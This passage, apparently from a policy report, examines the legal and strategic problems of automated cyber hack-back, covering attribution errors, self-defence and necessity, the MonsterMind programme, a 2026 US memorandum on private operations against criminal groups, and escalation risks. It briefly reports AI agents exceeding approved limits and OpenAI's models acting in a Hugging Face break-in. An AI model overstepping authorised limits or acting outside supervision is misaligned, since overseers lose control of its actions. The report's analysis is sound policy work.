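B also skipped the demand, the notice and the offer to negotiate. CCDCOE mentions this only briefly, since B's case had already failed, but these steps might have prevented the mistake. If B had accused C privately and waited, C could have denied the attack and perhaps produced evidence. The exception for urgent cases removes that safeguard when a false flag is most likely to work. Kaspersky took about four weeks to expose the false flag at the 2018 Olympics.

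### Honest mistakes in self-defence

The case for excusing an honest mistake is strongest in self-defence, where waiting for certainty can lead to deaths. In January 2020, Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing all 176 people on board. Iran said an air-defence crew had mistaken the airliner for an incoming missile. *The Downing of Flight PS752* (2021) considers several possible rules, including one that excuses any honest mistake and one that also requires the mistake to be reasonable.

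Under the first rule, a government could defend almost any error by insisting that the error was sincere. The second rule is more plausible, but it still leaves innocent victims without compensation. Regojo Montero, in an undergraduate thesis, proposes that a reasonable mistake should reduce the reparations a state owes, and treats Flight 752 as negligence that would not qualify for the reduction. That seems a fair compromise, but it is a proposal for what the law should be. CCDCOE takes the stricter view that mistakes can be unlawful uses of force, citing the ICJ's 2003 judgment in the *Oil Platforms* case between Iran and the United States.

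Even under the more lenient rule, a government would struggle to defend an automatic strike. It would have to show that relying on the software was reasonable, which would be very hard if the software had matched only an address or some reused code. Urgency is also a weaker argument here than it was for the air-defence crew, because a power company can often disconnect the computer under attack, while the crew had no similar way to avoid a missile.

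A state acting in self-defence must also respond during the attack or soon afterwards. *The Attribution Problem and Cyber Armed Attacks* (Finlay and Payne, 2019) uses WannaCry to illustrate why this is difficult. The malware infected more than 230,000 computers in 150 countries in a single day in May 2017. The United States attributed it to North Korea seven months later, and a White House adviser said it was more important "to do it right and not to do it fast". By then the right of self-defence might have lapsed, even if the attack had been serious enough to trigger it. A government that acts before it has good evidence, to avoid losing that right, may use force against the wrong state.

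### How much proof a state needs

International law has no single standard of proof. Chen and colleagues describe four that courts have used:

| Standard | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Prima facie evidence | Enough to support a claim unless the other side rebuts it |
| Preponderance of evidence | Stronger evidence than the other side's |
| Clear and convincing evidence | A high probability that the claim is true |
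| Beyond reasonable doubt | No room for rational doubt |

Courts tend to apply the third standard to countermeasures, according to CCDCOE. None of the standards has an official percentage, but the 68% probability of a correct state attribution in the earlier example would probably satisfy the second and not the third.

Many lawyers favour requiring stronger proof for more severe responses. Governments describe the standard more vaguely. Germany calls for "a sufficient level of confidence", Estonia calls for reasonable but not absolute certainty, and Brazil warns that the difficulty of attribution does not justify lowering the standard of proof.

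Chen and colleagues, two Chinese and two European lawyers, could not agree whether international law sets any standard of evidence outside a courtroom. The Europeans say it sets none, so a state acts on whatever evidence it has and takes the risk of being wrong. The Chinese lawyers say a state needs evidence above some threshold before it takes countermeasures or acts in self-defence, though they are unsure whether anyone can define that threshold. On either view, a state that acts on a wrong guess is responsible. If the guess turns out to be right, the attribution was good enough on the Europeans' view, but on the Chinese lawyers' view the state may still have acted improperly.

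Meeting a high standard therefore does not protect a state from liability, especially if its software acts often. Suppose a system takes countermeasures only when an attribution has a 95% chance of being correct, and does so 20 times. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one countermeasure hits the wrong state is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

All four lawyers say the accused state should not have to prove its innocence. The Chinese lawyers cite a 2015 report by a UN group of governmental experts, which found that tracing an attack to a state's territory or infrastructure may not be enough to attribute it to that state. An address match can often show no more than this. CCDCOE notes that a state should be able to support its accusations but has no duty to publish the evidence. France, Germany and Britain are among the states that insist they have no such duty. Withholding the evidence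 protects intelligence sources but makes it harder for other governments to spot a mistake.

Finlay and Payne would keep a strict test for the use of force but relax it for milder remedies. A victim could take countermeasures against the state where an attack appeared to originate, even without evidence that its government was involved. This would give governments a strong incentive to help investigate attacks from their territory. But it would also make framing a country much easier. State A could frame C by renting a server there, without having to imitate C's malware.

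A government might instead use a hack-back to gather better evidence, but the break-in may itself be unlawful. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the ICJ condemned how Britain had collected evidence in Albanian waters but still relied on that evidence. The Chinese lawyers think states should not base public attributions on unlawfully obtained evidence. If the analysis comes from an AI system, other governments may also be unable to check how it reached its answer. Chen and colleagues accept such tools for sorting large amounts of data but say the state must still justify each inference.

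### Four legal grounds for an automatic response

Stroppa considers which responses autonomous software could lawfully make outside armed conflict. She finds the first three grounds in the table highly problematic and cautiously accepts the fourth as possible.

| Legal ground | What must have happened | Must the state know which government is responsible? | If the response hits the wrong country |
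|---|---|---|---|
| Self-defence | An armed attack | Yes, on the traditional view | Unlawful, though some would excuse a reasonable mistake |
| Countermeasure | An unlawful act by a state | Yes | Unlawful |
| Necessity | A grave and imminent peril to an essential interest | No | Possibly lawful, if it does not seriously harm that country's essential interests |
| Retorsion | Any unfriendly act | No | Unfriendly but lawful |

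A state may use force in self-defence only in response to an armed attack, meaning one of the gravest uses of force. A cyberattack that kills people or destroys a lot of property would qualify, but the theft of data would not. Governments disagree about the cases in between. Several would count only attacks that cause death, injury or physical damage, while France, Norway and Singapore might also count severe disruption of critical infrastructure. When Stroppa wrote, no state had publicly classified any cyber operation as an armed attack. Software would also have to determine whether force was the last resort, how much was enough and whether it was too late to use it.

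Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and the United States accept that a state may defend itself against private groups. On that view, attributing an attack to a government matters less. But the group still operates from some state's territory, and most of the experts behind the *Tallinn Manual*, an influential but non-binding study of the law on cyber operations, would allow the victim state to use force there if the host state is unable or unwilling to stop the attack. A minority would require the host state's consent or the UN Security Council's authorisation.

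Necessity seems better suited to automated response because it does not depend on anyone being at fault. The *Tallinn Manual* experts accepted that states can plead necessity in cyberspace, and Stroppa, citing Schmitt, concludes that they can do so even if the attacker is unknown. Only a few governments have mentioned necessity in their published positions on cyberspace. France, one of them, says that invoking it is a political decision made case by case and that the measures must be peaceful. Lawyers disagree about whether necessity could ever justify the use of force.

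The other conditions for pleading necessity are strict. The peril must be objectively established, and the response must be the only way to protect the interest. If the power company can disconnect the machines under attack, its government has no case for disabling a server abroad. The plea might succeed if disconnecting them would black out a city and shutting down one foreign server would stop the attack. But if a hospital also relies on that server, shutting it down could seriously harm the other country's essential interests, and software that has only the server's address cannot detect this. A state pleading necessity does not have to name a culprit, but it can still be wrong about the danger or the alternatives.

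Retorsion covers unfriendly but lawful acts, such as expelling diplomats, ending voluntary aid, refusing connections from another country or luring its hackers into a decoy system. A state can take these steps without proving who was responsible or meeting any test of proportionality. If it targets the wrong country, it has given offence but not broken the law. Stroppa therefore thinks software could carry out some of these acts by itself, provided they clearly stay within the law.

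One example she suggests is software that could gain access to the attacker's network without using it, then leave the next step to the government. But gaining access may itself be unlawful on the French or Iranian view of sovereignty. Refusing connections on the state's own network, which is really containment, is a better example.

### Which objections depend on the technology

Stroppa's most recent sources date from 2023, and she often qualifies her conclusions with words such as "currently". Part of her argument, that nobody can encode qualitative assessments and human judgement in a computer program, is now out of date. Today's language models can weigh a written account of an attack, compare legal arguments and draft an assessment of proportionality. Their judgements may not be reliable enough to act on, because the models tested so far have been poor at estimating how likely they are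 to be right about attribution.

Her point that some evidence does not exist in cyberspace partly concerns access to that evidence. A better model would help only if an intelligence agency were willing to give the model its secret reports.

Other objections would remain even if the software were excellent. Governments have not agreed on what counts as an armed attack or a breach of sovereignty, so a program has no agreed definition to apply. Haataja describes classifying an attack as a political decision within a legal framework. A model might predict that decision, but the government would still have to make it. The demand to stop must also give the other state time to respond, and faster software cannot shorten that time.

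However, these rules do not explicitly require a person to make the decision. The objective test for attribution can even favour a program that correctly identifies the responsible state over a minister who deliberates for weeks and picks the wrong one. Haataja accepts in principle that software could act lawfully in self-defence if it could attribute the attack, recognise it as an armed attack and respond with no more force than necessary. Better technology would therefore weaken the legal objection to automation only to the extent that it reduced mistakes.

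Haataja illustrates how demanding this would be with an imaginary defence system called Chaos, which protects State A's networks. If it fails to block an attack, it traces the attack to State B and disrupts the computers responsible. Few governments would object if Chaos only traced the source. Disruption or limited physical effects would probably violate B's sovereignty, and significant physical damage would probably be a use of force. Chaos would therefore have to predict how its response would affect unfamiliar computers, and decide whether the original attack was serious enough to justify those effects.

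An automatic hack-back system is harder to keep lawful than a planned attack because it has to choose its target during an attack, from traces that the attacker may have planted. The planners of an offensive operation usually know the target and can test the intended effects in advance. The makers of Stuxnet, the malware that damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, designed it for the equipment there. It spread to computers in other countries but did not deliver its destructive payload to them.

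Acting before the damage occurs would be even harder to justify. In another of Haataja's examples, Chaos finds malware from State B that could open the floodgates of State A's dams. Australia and some other governments accept that a state may use force against an imminent attack. But State A could delete the malware instead, so it would have trouble showing that force was necessary.

Haataja recommends that states rigorously test such software before using it, limit where it can spread, and include a timer that makes it erase itself. These precautions would reduce accidental damage in third countries, but they would have done little for State C, because B intended to hit its power authority.

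## Who may authorise action on foreign systems, and how errors could escalate

In August 2014 Edward Snowden, the former contractor who had leaked secrets of the US National Security Agency (NSA) the year before, told WIRED magazine about MonsterMind, a real program that resembled the imaginary Chaos. It was meant to look for signs of foreign cyberattacks in internet traffic and block them before they entered the United States. Similar programs had existed for decades. Schneier (2014), in *New Snowden Interview in Wired*, quotes WIRED as saying that the new part was that MonsterMind "would automatically fire back, with no human involvement".

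Snowden objected that attackers often route their traffic through innocent countries and can fake its origin. The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* repeats his example, in which somebody in China makes an attack look Russian, "and then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital". The Register's *Snowden on NSA's MonsterMind TERROR* also reports his fear that the country hit by mistake would retaliate.

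An attacker can make someone else look responsible in two ways. The attacker can forge the return address on traffic that needs no reply, such as a flood of junk data, and the machine at that address has no part in the attack. Breaking into a network requires replies, so the attacker has to control a real machine, which may well belong to a hospital. Better tracing would expose a forged address, but it would not help in the second case, because the trace to the hospital would be correct.

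Accounts differ on how far the NSA had got with MonsterMind. The Register reports that the agency had developed it, while The Christian Science Monitor describes it as "in the works". Zetter (2014), writing for WIRED, calls the details "scant" and reports only that the system "could be used" for retaliatory strikes. SecurityWeek's *NSA Has New Cyberwarfare Tool, Snowden Documents Show* reports that WIRED had reviewed some leaked documents and that the NSA declined to comment. Nobody has confirmed that the agency finished the system or that it ever struck anything. If Snowden was right, people inside the NSA took automatic retaliation seriously, but the case offers no evidence of how well it would work.

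### What the August 2026 memorandum allows

The clearest public American rules on acting against foreign hackers are much more recent, and they require a person's approval. On August 12, 2026, President Trump signed the memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*. It creates a programme under which vetted American companies may break into the systems of foreign criminal groups to collect information secretly or to disrupt and destroy. The companies work under contract to the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security, and one official from each department directs the programme. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* gives as the main reason that Americans reported losing more than $20.8 billion to such crime in 2025.

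The two directors must review every "cyber operations package" and approve it in writing before the company acts. The law firm Wiley, in *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026), therefore concludes that the memorandum does not authorise companies to hack back on their own. A company would break this rule if it ran a system like MonsterMind that chose its own targets.

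The memorandum does not define a package. Cooper and Chertoff (2026), in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, take it to mean a proposal that identifies targets and procedures. If a package names three servers and the commands to run on them, the directors have reviewed the specific action. If it names a criminal group and lets an AI agent find the group's servers, they have approved something closer to a general procedure, and software chooses the servers, which is the step most likely to go wrong. The memorandum also directs officials to use automation "wherever appropriate" to streamline the programme, but does not list which parts. Automating the paperwork would do little harm, but software that recommends approval could miss errors, as a tired reviewer might.

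Cooper and Chertoff warn that an agent bypassing its limits would by definition be acting outside government supervision, which would expose the company to lawsuits. Written approval does little to stop an agent that has already started, and Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack* (2026) says agents could exceed their limits at machine speed.

The memorandum requires a company that discovers its activity has exceeded the approved limits to stop the operation, carry out "minimization procedures" and immediately notify the programme's managers. In American surveillance practice, minimization procedures restrict the use of information about Americans. The memorandum's three examples of what falls outside the limits are an American person, a computer in the United States and a computer that an American controls.

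These are only examples, so accidentally hitting a German hospital would also count if the hospital's server was outside the approved limits. A larger gap is that the duty to stop covers mistakes in choosing the target much less well than mistakes in carrying out the operation. If the government approves an attack on a server because its intelligence wrongly ties the server to a criminal group, and the company attacks exactly that server and stays within every limit, the duty does not apply. The public text also does not require anyone to tell the foreign owner or the owner's government.

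A further clause bars the directors from approving operations with "Critical Outcomes", meaning those likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) says such operations are not authorised, but Cooper and Chertoff point out that the text only stops the two directors from approving them and leaves open whether somebody more senior could.

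The limit applies only if a critical outcome, such as a death, is "likely". The directors may therefore approve shutting down a server even if there is a one-in-20 chance that this would cut off a hospital ward and kill a patient. A company must report at once if it comes to believe that an approved operation "may" have a critical outcome, which is a lower threshold, but that clause does not require the company to stop. The limit also does not rule out operations that break another country's law, or violate its sovereignty on the French view, but fall well short of a use of force.

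### When a state's hackers count as criminals

The programme covers criminal groups but not governments, so someone must decide which category a group falls into. The memorandum excludes groups that are formally part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under its direction. Officials must presume that a group has no such tie unless "clear intelligence" shows one.

Most errors discussed so far involve blaming a state for something it did not do. This presumption makes officials more likely to make the opposite error of treating a state's own hackers as ordinary criminals. Suppose 100 foreign groups attack American companies and governments wholly direct 20 of them. If American agencies have clear intelligence on 12 of the 20, the other 8 remain eligible as targets along with the 80 criminal groups, so governments direct about 9% of the eligible groups. If the agencies have clear intelligence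 on only 5, the share rises to about 16%.

The groups missed are also likely to be the ones best at hiding their connections. Steptoe's *Private Sector Hackers* argues that in hybrid warfare, states attack through criminals and other deniable partners and deliberately avoid leaving clear intelligence of this kind. But if the presumption were reversed, any gang that could hint at friends in an intelligence service would become untouchable.

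Even with perfect intelligence, the word "wholly" in the memorandum would leave some cases unsettled. Defense One's *The Russian hurdle in Trump’s new offensive cyber program* (2026) gives two Russian examples. In 2017 the Justice Department charged two officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, with directing criminal hackers who broke into Yahoo. One of the hackers also broke into other systems for personal profit. The US Treasury says the alleged leader of Evil Corp, a cybercrime organisation, worked for the FSB and took on projects for the Russian state while the organisation stole money. In neither case are the hackers clearly off limits under the memorandum, because the FSB apparently did not direct everything they did.

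*The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, states that the memorandum "expressly forbids going after state-associated groups". The public text does not support this, because a group can be associated with a state, take its money and carry out some of its orders without being wholly under its direction. Baker McKenzie's *United States President Authorizes Private Sector Cyber Operations Program* (2026) follows the wording more closely, describing the targets as foreign, "non-government" groups. Cooper and Chertoff, by contrast, suggest that the presumption may signal a priority on disrupting the criminals whom states use as proxies.

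Evil Corp would be off limits on CSIS's reading, but it might be a high-priority target on Cooper and Chertoff's. The memorandum's classified annex could narrow the public wording, so CSIS may be right about the policy even though it is wrong about the text.

Michael Daniel, who coordinated cybersecurity at the White House under President Obama, sees an advantage in the ambiguity about a group's ties to Moscow. He told Defense One that Moscow would have to either admit its relationship with the group or "let the group take the damage". That could work against well-known criminals, but Daniel also warned that the consequences could be much more serious if a company accidentally hit undercover intelligence staff. The approach therefore depends on Washington knowing more about the group than the presumption requires.

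The presumption that no state is behind a group makes the group a permitted target under American policy, but it also weakens the case for the operation under international law. This problem has had little attention. If officials assume no state is involved, they cannot easily justify breaking into a server abroad as a countermeasure unless the host government itself broke the law, for example by knowingly sheltering the hackers. Otherwise, they would need the host's consent, a plea of necessity, or the British view that the break-in violates no rule.

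The Department of Homeland Security did not answer when Defense One asked who would be responsible if a target were misidentified. Under international law, the United States would be responsible, since the companies act on its instructions. The public text does not settle how the government and the company would divide the cost.

### The missing procedures

The operating procedures, due by October 11, 2026, were supposed to close many of these gaps. They are meant to include standard forms for identifying targets, a way to check operations against those of other agencies, and a framework for making sure only eligible groups are targeted. Four days after the deadline, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that the administration was still preparing the program, and that payment and protections for companies remained unresolved.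 The government does not appear to have published the procedures since. It may have issued them in secret, because parts must follow the classified annex. Steptoe expects the first status report in February 2027.

Experts disagree about whether the programme can act quickly. CSIS warns that sorting state hackers from criminals could take months of intelligence work, by which time the chance to act may have gone. It recommends that the government draw up a list of permitted targets in advance and share the intelligence with the companies. This would get the slow work done before an attack. The list would need constant revision, though, because a criminal group can start working for a state after officials have cleared it as a target.

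At the Institute for Security and Technology's panel, Nick Leiserson argued that the design can offer either speed or deconfliction, which means keeping one agency's operation from wrecking another's. His example was a company disrupting a group just as prosecutors were about to indict its members. Another panellist, Jason Kikta, called it "farcical" to think that private companies would be better at attribution than the NSA. Companies sometimes have data that the NSA lacks because they run the networks under attack, but this data helps more with finding the machine used in an attack than with identifying who gives the orders.

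The companies best able to act on a large scale may also decline to take part. In *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble* (2026), former Justice Department official Leonard Bailey argues that their executives are unlikely to accept such ill-defined legal and operational risks.

### How the US military, Japan and Britain decide

The military and intelligence agencies carry out most operations against a foreign government's hackers. Under President Obama, a directive known as PPD-20 required agencies to consult at length before American cyber operations. The first Trump administration replaced it in 2018 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which delegated authority to the defence secretary so that commanders could act more freely.

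When the Biden administration considered restricting that authority in 2022, supporters defended it mainly on grounds of speed. The two chairmen of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up, counted timely planning among the most important recent improvements in the country's cyber capability in their *Letter to Joseph R. Biden, President of the United States* (2022). Representative Mike Gallagher argued that quick operations are an essential deterrent against adversaries, according to WisPolitics' *U.S. Rep. Gallagher* (2022). Both were defending faster decisions by people, and their arguments do not extend easily to software that strikes within seconds, because operations of this kind still take planning.

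Japan has chosen a more public procedure in its active cyber defence law, which parliament passed in May 2025 and the government is phasing in by 2027. Specially appointed police officers may enter and disable a server being used for an attack, for instance by deleting the attack software, if leaving it alone would risk serious harm to life, health or property. The prime minister can order the armed forces to take similar measures against an exceptionally organised and planned attack from abroad. An independent commission must approve an operation beforehand, but if there is no time to ask, officials can act first and notify it afterwards. They must also consult the foreign minister if the server is in another country.

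Under Japan's test, officials judge how dangerous the server is, so they do not have to name a government before they act. This fits the legal plea of necessity, which a panel of experts advising the Japanese government had pointed to because it does not require naming a government either. The test removes the risk of accusing the wrong state, but officials could still disable the wrong machine. The emergency exception could also become the normal route, because the police power itself applies only when the need is urgent. The commission would then mostly review cases after the police had already disabled the server.

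In Britain, the approval required depends on the purpose of the operation. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister issues a warrant for hacking that collects information, and a judicial commissioner, a current or former senior judge, must approve it. In urgent cases, the hacking can begin before the commissioner approves the warrant, but the commissioner must decide within three working days, and a refusal ends the warrant. To disrupt systems abroad, the intelligence agencies can use the Intelligence Services Act 1994, which lets a minister authorise acts overseas without a judge. In urgent cases, a senior official can sign the authorisation if the minister has expressly approved the act.

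| System | Who approves | In an emergency | Does approval depend on whether a state is responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US programme against criminal groups | Two officials, in writing | No exception in the public text | Yes: no clear intelligence that a government runs the group |
| US military operations | The defence secretary or commanders, under delegated authority | Details are secret | Details are secret |
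| Japan | An independent commission | Officials act first and notify the commission | No, but the armed forces need an attack from abroad |
| Britain, collecting information | A minister and a judicial commissioner | The commissioner decides within three working days | No |
| Britain, disrupting systems abroad | A minister | An official signs once the minister agrees | No |

None of the public rules lets software decide on its own to enter a foreign system. Even in Japan's fastest procedure, an officer judges whether the danger is urgent. The emergency procedures differ mainly in when a second person checks the decision. A check three days later is much less useful when a server has been disabled than when data is being secretly copied, because officials can stop the copying and delete the copies.

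### Pre-authorising narrow actions

Baldoni, a former head of Italy's national cybersecurity agency, proposes that governments define in advance when companies may take narrow, reversible measures on systems they control, such as revoking access, isolating resources or suspending an AI agent. Defensive agents could also block connections or redirect traffic almost instantly within those limits. Entering the infrastructure of an adversary or a third country would still require a government's authorisation.

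Drawing the boundary by who controls the machine is sensible, because a company knows that but usually does not know who is behind an attack. This rule would also have suited the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI could have stopped its own models without anyone accusing a state or touching a foreign server, if it had noticed sooner what they were doing. Baldoni cites Microsoft's help to Ukraine in 2022 as an example of what a company can do on its own systems. Microsoft detected destructive malware hours before the Russian invasion, alerted Kyiv and sent new protection to customers through its security software.

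The boundary is less clear for a large cloud company. If an American provider suspends an account that attackers have taken over, it acts on its own system, but the account may run a hospital's booking service in Poland. This is technically containment, although the harm falls abroad and the people affected have no say in the rule. Calling the suspension "reversible" can also mislead, because patients will still have missed appointments even if the provider can restore the account in a minute. A pre-authorised measure therefore needs a limit on who may lose service and for how long, as well as a way to reverse it.

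Supporters of faster authority could object that Baldoni's rule sacrifices too much protection. Attackers can rent a new server in an afternoon, so if a government takes a week to approve an operation, they will often have abandoned the old one. Disabling a server would protect everyone, whereas blocking it at home protects one network and lets attackers keep using it against others. This is the best argument for acting abroad quickly, especially against ransomware, where a delay of a few hours can increase the number of victims.

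A partial answer is to prepare the decision earlier. Officials could examine a criminal group's known servers in advance, check what else runs on them, ask the host country for consent and approve a particular action. When an attack began, a person would only have to confirm that the facts had not changed. CSIS's list of permitted targets would be a step towards this, but the approval has to cover particular machines, not just groups, and it should expire quickly because servers change hands.

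Pre-authorising entry into any server that meets a general description, such as "sending ransomware commands", would be much riskier. An attacker who learned the description could send such commands from a server that somebody else depends on and trick the government into attacking it. An attacker could trigger a mistaken block on a domestic network in the same way, but there the defender can at least see what has stopped working.

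### Why better detection can weaken deterrence

Gallagher's claim that quick operations deter adversaries assumes that adversaries expect to be punished if they attack and not otherwise. In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) modelled mathematically what happens when the defender is unsure whom to punish. Several potential attackers each decide whether to attack. The defender then receives a signal that may miss an attack, point to the wrong attacker or indicate an attack that never took place. The defender wants to retaliate against the guilty party and is worse off if it retaliates against an innocent one.

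A simplified version with invented numbers shows how it works. Let q be the probability that a suspect is guilty, g the defender's gain from punishing a guilty suspect and c the cost of punishing an innocent one. Retaliation pays if:

qg > (1 − q)c, or q > c ÷ (g + c)

If punishing an innocent country does three times as much harm as punishing a guilty one does good, the defender should retaliate only when q, the probability that the suspected country is guilty, is above 75%.

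Suppose there are two suspects, countries A and B, which attack equally often. Traces that point to B appear in 80% of B's attacks and 20% of A's. When the defender sees such traces, the probability that B is guilty is 80%, so it retaliates. If A starts attacking three times as often, the same traces give:

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 3 × 0.2) ≈ 57%

B is no longer suspect enough to punish, although neither its behaviour nor the evidence against it has changed. A's aggression makes B less suspect, which gives B more reason to attack. This feedback is limited because B's extra attacks make it more suspect again. If both attack three times as often, the probability returns to 80%. Baliga and colleagues therefore find that the model still has a single equilibrium.

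Detecting more attacks can also make matters worse. Suppose A and B each launch 100 attacks. At first the defender detects 60 attacks with traces pointing to A, of which A carried out 50 and B 10. A is guilty in 83% of these cases, so the defender retaliates. Then it installs a better sensor, which finds another 40 of B's attacks, all relayed through servers in A. Now 100 attacks point to A, but A carried out only half of them. The defender stops retaliating against A, and B still goes unpunished. If the defender kept a record of which sensor caught each attack, it could still trust the old detections. Threat feeds that merge their sources discard this record.

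Demanding more certainty before retaliating can also weaken deterrence. Suppose 100 attacks point to A, which carried out 80 of them. If the defender considers 80% certainty enough to retaliate but 67% too little, it retaliates for all 100. Further investigation then proves A's guilt in 40 cases and leaves 60 unclear, of which A carried out 40. The probability of A's guilt in each unclear case is now 67%, so the defender holds back, and A is punished for half as many of its attacks. But the investigation also prevents 20 retaliations against A for attacks it did not carry out. That may justify weaker deterrence, particularly if a wrongful strike could start a conflict.

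Some improvements strengthen deterrence without such a trade-off. In the model, deterrence depends on how much more likely a country is to be punished if it attacks than if it does not. Fewer false alarms therefore strengthen deterrence, and so does missing an attack instead of blaming the wrong party for it. False blame weakens deterrence in two ways, because the guilty country escapes punishment and the innocent one learns that restraint does not protect it. A classifier that abstains when it is unsure who attacked has nearly the same effect as missing the attack.

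The model also partly supports automation. A defender deters more effectively if it can commit in advance to retaliating in cases where it would later prefer not to, and a system that retaliates without human approval is about as firm a commitment as a government could make. But Baliga and colleagues find that the defender should not commit to retaliating more after every signal. Potential attackers must also know about the commitment for it to have any effect, so a secret MonsterMind would have deterred nobody, but announcing the rule would show a third country how to trigger it.

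These findings concern incentives and do not measure how states behave. Real governments may not know how good their rivals' attribution is. The model also ends with retaliation, so a wrongly punished country cannot respond.

### Whether a misdirected response would escalate

A state struck by mistake might well retaliate, and nobody has a good estimate of how often this would happen. There is no confirmed public case in which a government struck the wrong state's computers because of a false attribution and the victim hit back. Governments keep most cyber operations secret, so such a case could have happened without becoming public. The available evidence comes from near misses, accidents, responses to correctly aimed operations, and experiments.

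The closest call came in February 1998, when the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq. Hackers broke into a series of Defense Department computers, partly through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, and some officials suspected Iraq. Investigators traced the break-ins to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had been helping them. An automatic strike on the apparent source would have hit a friendly country, and retaliation against Iraq would have punished it for something it had not done. Officials waited, and the error did no harm. The case is stronger evidence for delaying a response than for any prediction about escalation.

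According to The Register, Snowden said that NSA hackers accidentally disabled a central Syrian router in 2012 while trying to install a tap, cutting off most of the country's internet. One of them reportedly joked that they could always blame Israel. The lack of any known Syrian retaliation is weak evidence of restraint, because Syria was in a civil war and may never have learned who was responsible, and because the story rests on Snowden's account.

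Attackers sometimes retaliate. Crowell & Moring report that after an American operation against Flax Typhoon, a group of hackers based in China, the hackers launched a flood of traffic in response, but stopped when they learned that their target was the FBI. A private company might not inspire the same caution. Chris Painter, a former State Department cyber coordinator, told Defense One that companies in the new programme could "paint the target on themselves".

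Experiments also suggest restraint. *Cyber and Crisis Escalation* (Schneider, 2017) examined war games at the US Naval War College and found that players were generally reluctant to answer cyberattacks with force. *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (Kreps and Schneider, 2019) surveyed Americans and found them less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with similar effects. However, players and survey respondents do not face the voters of a country that has just lost its electricity. The studies also provide little evidence about how people react when they are innocent and believe that the other side attacked without cause, as State C would after its nationwide blackout in the CCDCOE scenario.

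States do not always respond to cyberattacks with restraint. In May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers. Israel and Hamas were already exchanging fire, which suggests that the surrounding conflict affects the response more than the cyberattack does. A misdirected cyber strike between friendly countries would probably end in an apology and compensation. But during a crisis, the same strike on a power grid or missile warning system could be taken as the start of a war.

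Steptoe describes a slower kind of escalation, in which a government whose criminal partners came under attack might support more hacking of American companies, including many not involved in the programme. That seems more likely than a war, and harder to recognise, because each new attack would look like ordinary crime.

Volume could make even a small risk significant. Suppose a programme carries out 1,000 operations a year, 5% of them hit the wrong party, and 1% of those mistakes lead to serious retaliation. The chance of at least one such retaliation in a year is:

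1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

The 1% is a guess, and mistakes affecting a state's own systems would be far more dangerous than those affecting a bakery's. But the calculation shows why a good record over the first 20 operations would be weak evidence about the next thousand.

The reassuring evidence from 1998, the Flax Typhoon case and the war games is a limited guide to automation, because people decided whether to respond and had time to ask who the other side was and whether a fight was worth having. If two governments both used systems that struck back within ten seconds, each could treat the other's response as a new attack, and they could exchange 360 strikes in the first hour. Officials would then have to decide how to end a conflict that neither side had chosen to begin, and each side's logs would correctly show the other attacking.
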